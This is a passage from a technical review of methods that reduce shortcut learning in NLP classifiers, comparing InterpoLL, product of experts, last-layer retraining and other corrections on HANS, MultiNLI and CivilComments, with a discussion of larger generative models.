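Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, developed a version of this idea called InterpoLL, aimed at shortcuts:

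1. Train a small model on the average loss. Call the examples it gets wrong "minority" examples and the rest "majority" examples.
2. For each majority example, pick a random minority example with the same label.
3. Mix their representations z in a random proportion λ between 0 and 0.5:

$$z = (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{majority}} + \lambda\, z_{\text{minority}}$$

4. Train the main model on the mixture with the original label, and leave the minority examples as they are.

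In the worked example from the first section, suppose one feature is 1 when a hypothesis contains "never" and 0 otherwise, and the small model relies on that word. Before mixing, the feature averages 0.95 for contradictions and 0.05 for entailments. With an average λ of 0.25, the averages become 0.71 and 0.29. A feature that correctly identifies contradictions would not change, because both examples in each mixture have the same label. Mixing therefore weakens the cue relative to the correct feature but doesn't remove it.

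The table compares InterpoLL with other methods, all using BERT base. LISA is an earlier mixing method that needs group labels.

| Method | MultiNLI | HANS | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 84.9% | 62.4% | 85.2% | 63.5% |
| Mixup | 84.7% | 69.3% | 84.9% | 66.9% |
| LISA | 84.5% | 72.2% | 84.4% | 70.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 84.4% | 72.3% | 83.7% | 69.8% |
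| Group DRO | 84.3% | 72.5% | 82.1% | 69.5% |
| InterpoLL | 84.6% | 75.6% | 84.7% | 73.9% |

InterpoLL had the highest scores on HANS and the minority groups, with almost no loss of average accuracy. Training took five hours on MultiNLI, compared with four for average-loss training and eight for Just Train Twice. Mixing in the opposite direction, which adds majority features to minority examples, lowered accuracy on HANS.

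In one robustness test, Korakakis and colleagues gave 5% of the training examples wrong labels. Accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.9% to 41.8% for the model trained to minimize average loss, while InterpoLL scored 64.8%. So few wrong labels would not normally halve a model's accuracy, and something else in the set-up may have caused the drop. Other researchers need to repeat the test to check InterpoLL's apparent advantage on noisy data.

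### Eight ways of training on two text tasks

In 2026 *UNMASK* compared corrections on NLI and toxicity, using the cues its automated audit had found. The table shows averages over three runs, with overall accuracy for HANS and worst-group accuracy in the other columns.

| Method | BERT, HANS | BERT, MultiNLI | BERT, CivilComments | RoBERTa, HANS | RoBERTa, MultiNLI | RoBERTa, CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
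| Average loss | 52.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% | 74.5% | 71.3% | 55.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | not reported | 37.9% | 71.8% | not reported | 70.9% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model on balanced groups | 56.8% | 68.6% | 67.0% | 76.7% | 74.0% | 71.8% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 71.3% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 64.9% |
| Product of experts with reweighting | 65.0% | 73.2% | 64.7% | 78.6% | 77.0% | 61.8% |
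| SCER | 59.6% | 73.9% | 67.1% | 75.3% | 77.0% | 67.6% |
| LEACE | 57.3% | 35.2% | 65.4% | 71.6% | 71.3% | 64.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 58.2% | 62.5% | left out | 72.5% | 70.1% | left out |

SCER, from *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), trains a model to do better on its worst-performing group and penalises it for representing the spurious cue. On NLI, SCER used only negation as the cue, which may explain why it does better on the MultiNLI negation groups than on HANS, a test of reliance on word overlap.

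Product of experts with reweighting raised BERT's HANS score by 12.58 points. Last-layer retraining did not help on NLI. A variant that followed Kirichenko and colleagues' original recipe scored 51.3% on HANS with BERT, slightly below average-loss training. But last-layer retraining was the best method on CivilComments, where it raised BERT from 58.97% to 71.84%. A program had assigned the groups, but the result still matched the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reached with hand-labelled groups.

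The HANS gain looks impressive partly because uncorrected BERT started nine or ten points lower than in the earlier studies of cue-only models. The corrected model only ended within the usual range of those studies. Short training may explain the low starting score, since HANS accuracy keeps improving after MultiNLI accuracy levels off. According to the published settings, BERT made about 1,900 weight updates on MultiNLI, so training ended before the learning rate reached its peak at 2,000 updates.

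Even the best correction left much of the shortcut in place. On pairs where the rules give the wrong answer, BERT with the reweighted product of experts was correct 55% of the time for lexical overlap, 19% for subsequences and 35% for constituents. The MultiNLI column is imprecise because the worst group has only 87 examples, so each one changes the accuracy by more than a percentage point.

LEACE lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy on MultiNLI by about 15 points, as expected when a method erases features the task needs. On HANS, it raised accuracy on examples where word overlap misleads but lowered accuracy on entailment examples to 72%, while every other method stayed above 97% on the latter.

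*UNMASK* omitted Just Train Twice from its CivilComments comparison because the first model misclassified only about 3% of the examples, too few for the second stage to work. Liu and colleagues had avoided this problem on the same dataset, so ending the first model's training earlier might have made the comparison possible.

### Why the ranking reverses

*UNMASK* attributes the reversal to the structure of the cues. In CivilComments, identity words occur mainly with one label, "toxic", and the network already separates toxic from harmless comments well, so a new last layer only has to reweight the network's features. In NLI, the cues are syntactic patterns spread over three labels, and one layer may be too simple to correct them all. *UNMASK* does not test this explanation.

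Some evidence from images fits this. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports that more labels made it harder to improve worst-group performance without losing average accuracy, even when the number of groups stayed the same.

But MultiNLI's three labels cannot fully explain why last-layer retraining failed in *UNMASK*. The method gained 8.8 points on MultiNLI's worst group in Kirichenko and colleagues' study and 9.9 points on HANS in Korakakis and colleagues' comparison. In *UNMASK*, it made BERT much worse on MultiNLI but left RoBERTa almost unchanged, although both models had the same three labels. With the original recipe, BERT's ordinary MultiNLI accuracy was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three runs, while RoBERTa's stayed between 87.3% and 87.6%. The failure therefore seems to come partly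 from unstable retraining on BERT's features.

Last-layer retraining reduced BERT's reliance on the NLI cues. Removing a cue from the text changed the model's predictions 62% less than before, compared with 52% less for the product of experts. But only the product of experts improved accuracy, so a fall in reliance is not enough to show that a correction works.

Class imbalance may explain much of the success on CivilComments. Toxic comments are rare there, and BERT's worst group after average-loss training was toxic comments that mention Christians. Balancing the groups also balances the labels, which makes the new layer more likely to predict "toxic". In Yang and colleagues' comparison, retraining the classifier on data balanced only by label reached 67.8%, four points below the result in *UNMASK*. MultiNLI's labels are already balanced, so the same gain isn't available there.

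A direct test would be to retrain the last layer on CivilComments twice, once with balanced labels and once with balanced groups. Repeating this on a two-label version of MultiNLI would show whether the number of labels matters. If label balance explains the reversal, the two retrained models should perform similarly on CivilComments, and last-layer retraining should still fail on two-label MultiNLI.

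### From BERT to large generative models

The main results above come from classifiers with at most a few hundred million parameters. Better pretraining does not reliably reduce the need for correction. Without correction, RoBERTa scored 22 points higher than BERT on HANS but three points lower on CivilComments.

The best evidence that a correction works on larger models comes from InterpoLL. It raised the HANS score from 70.8% to 77.4% for GPT-2 large, a generative model with about 750 million parameters, and from 78.9% to 84.5% for a T5 model with 3 billion. The gains were similar, at 6.6 and 5.6 percentage points. But both models are old and small by the standards of 2026, and the researchers used them for tasks with fixed labels, not to write free text.

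Group DRO and last-layer retraining on balanced groups need groups defined by a label and a cue, but an open-ended answer has no single label. Reward models are closer to the classifiers in these studies because each training pair has a known preferred answer. In preference training, the length correction for DPO is already a counterpart to a product of experts. It is an open question whether last-layer retraining would work as well on preference data.

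Training a generative model differently may also help. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) trains a language model to predict the text from the label, the reverse of ordinary classification. Each training text starts with a token for its label. To classify a new text, the model tries each label token in turn and picks the label that makes the text most probable:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

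The loss covers every word, so a cue such as "never" can reduce only a small part of it, and the model must learn the rest of the text to reduce it further. These classifiers did best on all five of the study's tests with shifted data, which included both images and text. The result doesn't show that chat models avoid shortcuts, because a chat model asked to classify a text predicts the label from the text, as ordinary classifiers do.

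Developers often can't retrain a commercial model and can change only the prompt. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines worst-group gains from changing the prompt on CivilComments and MultiNLI, using a starting prompt and eleven one-line edits for each task. As its title indicates, a gain with one model may not carry over to another. The MultiNLI groups are genres, so the MultiNLI results do not show whether a better prompt reduces reliance on negation.
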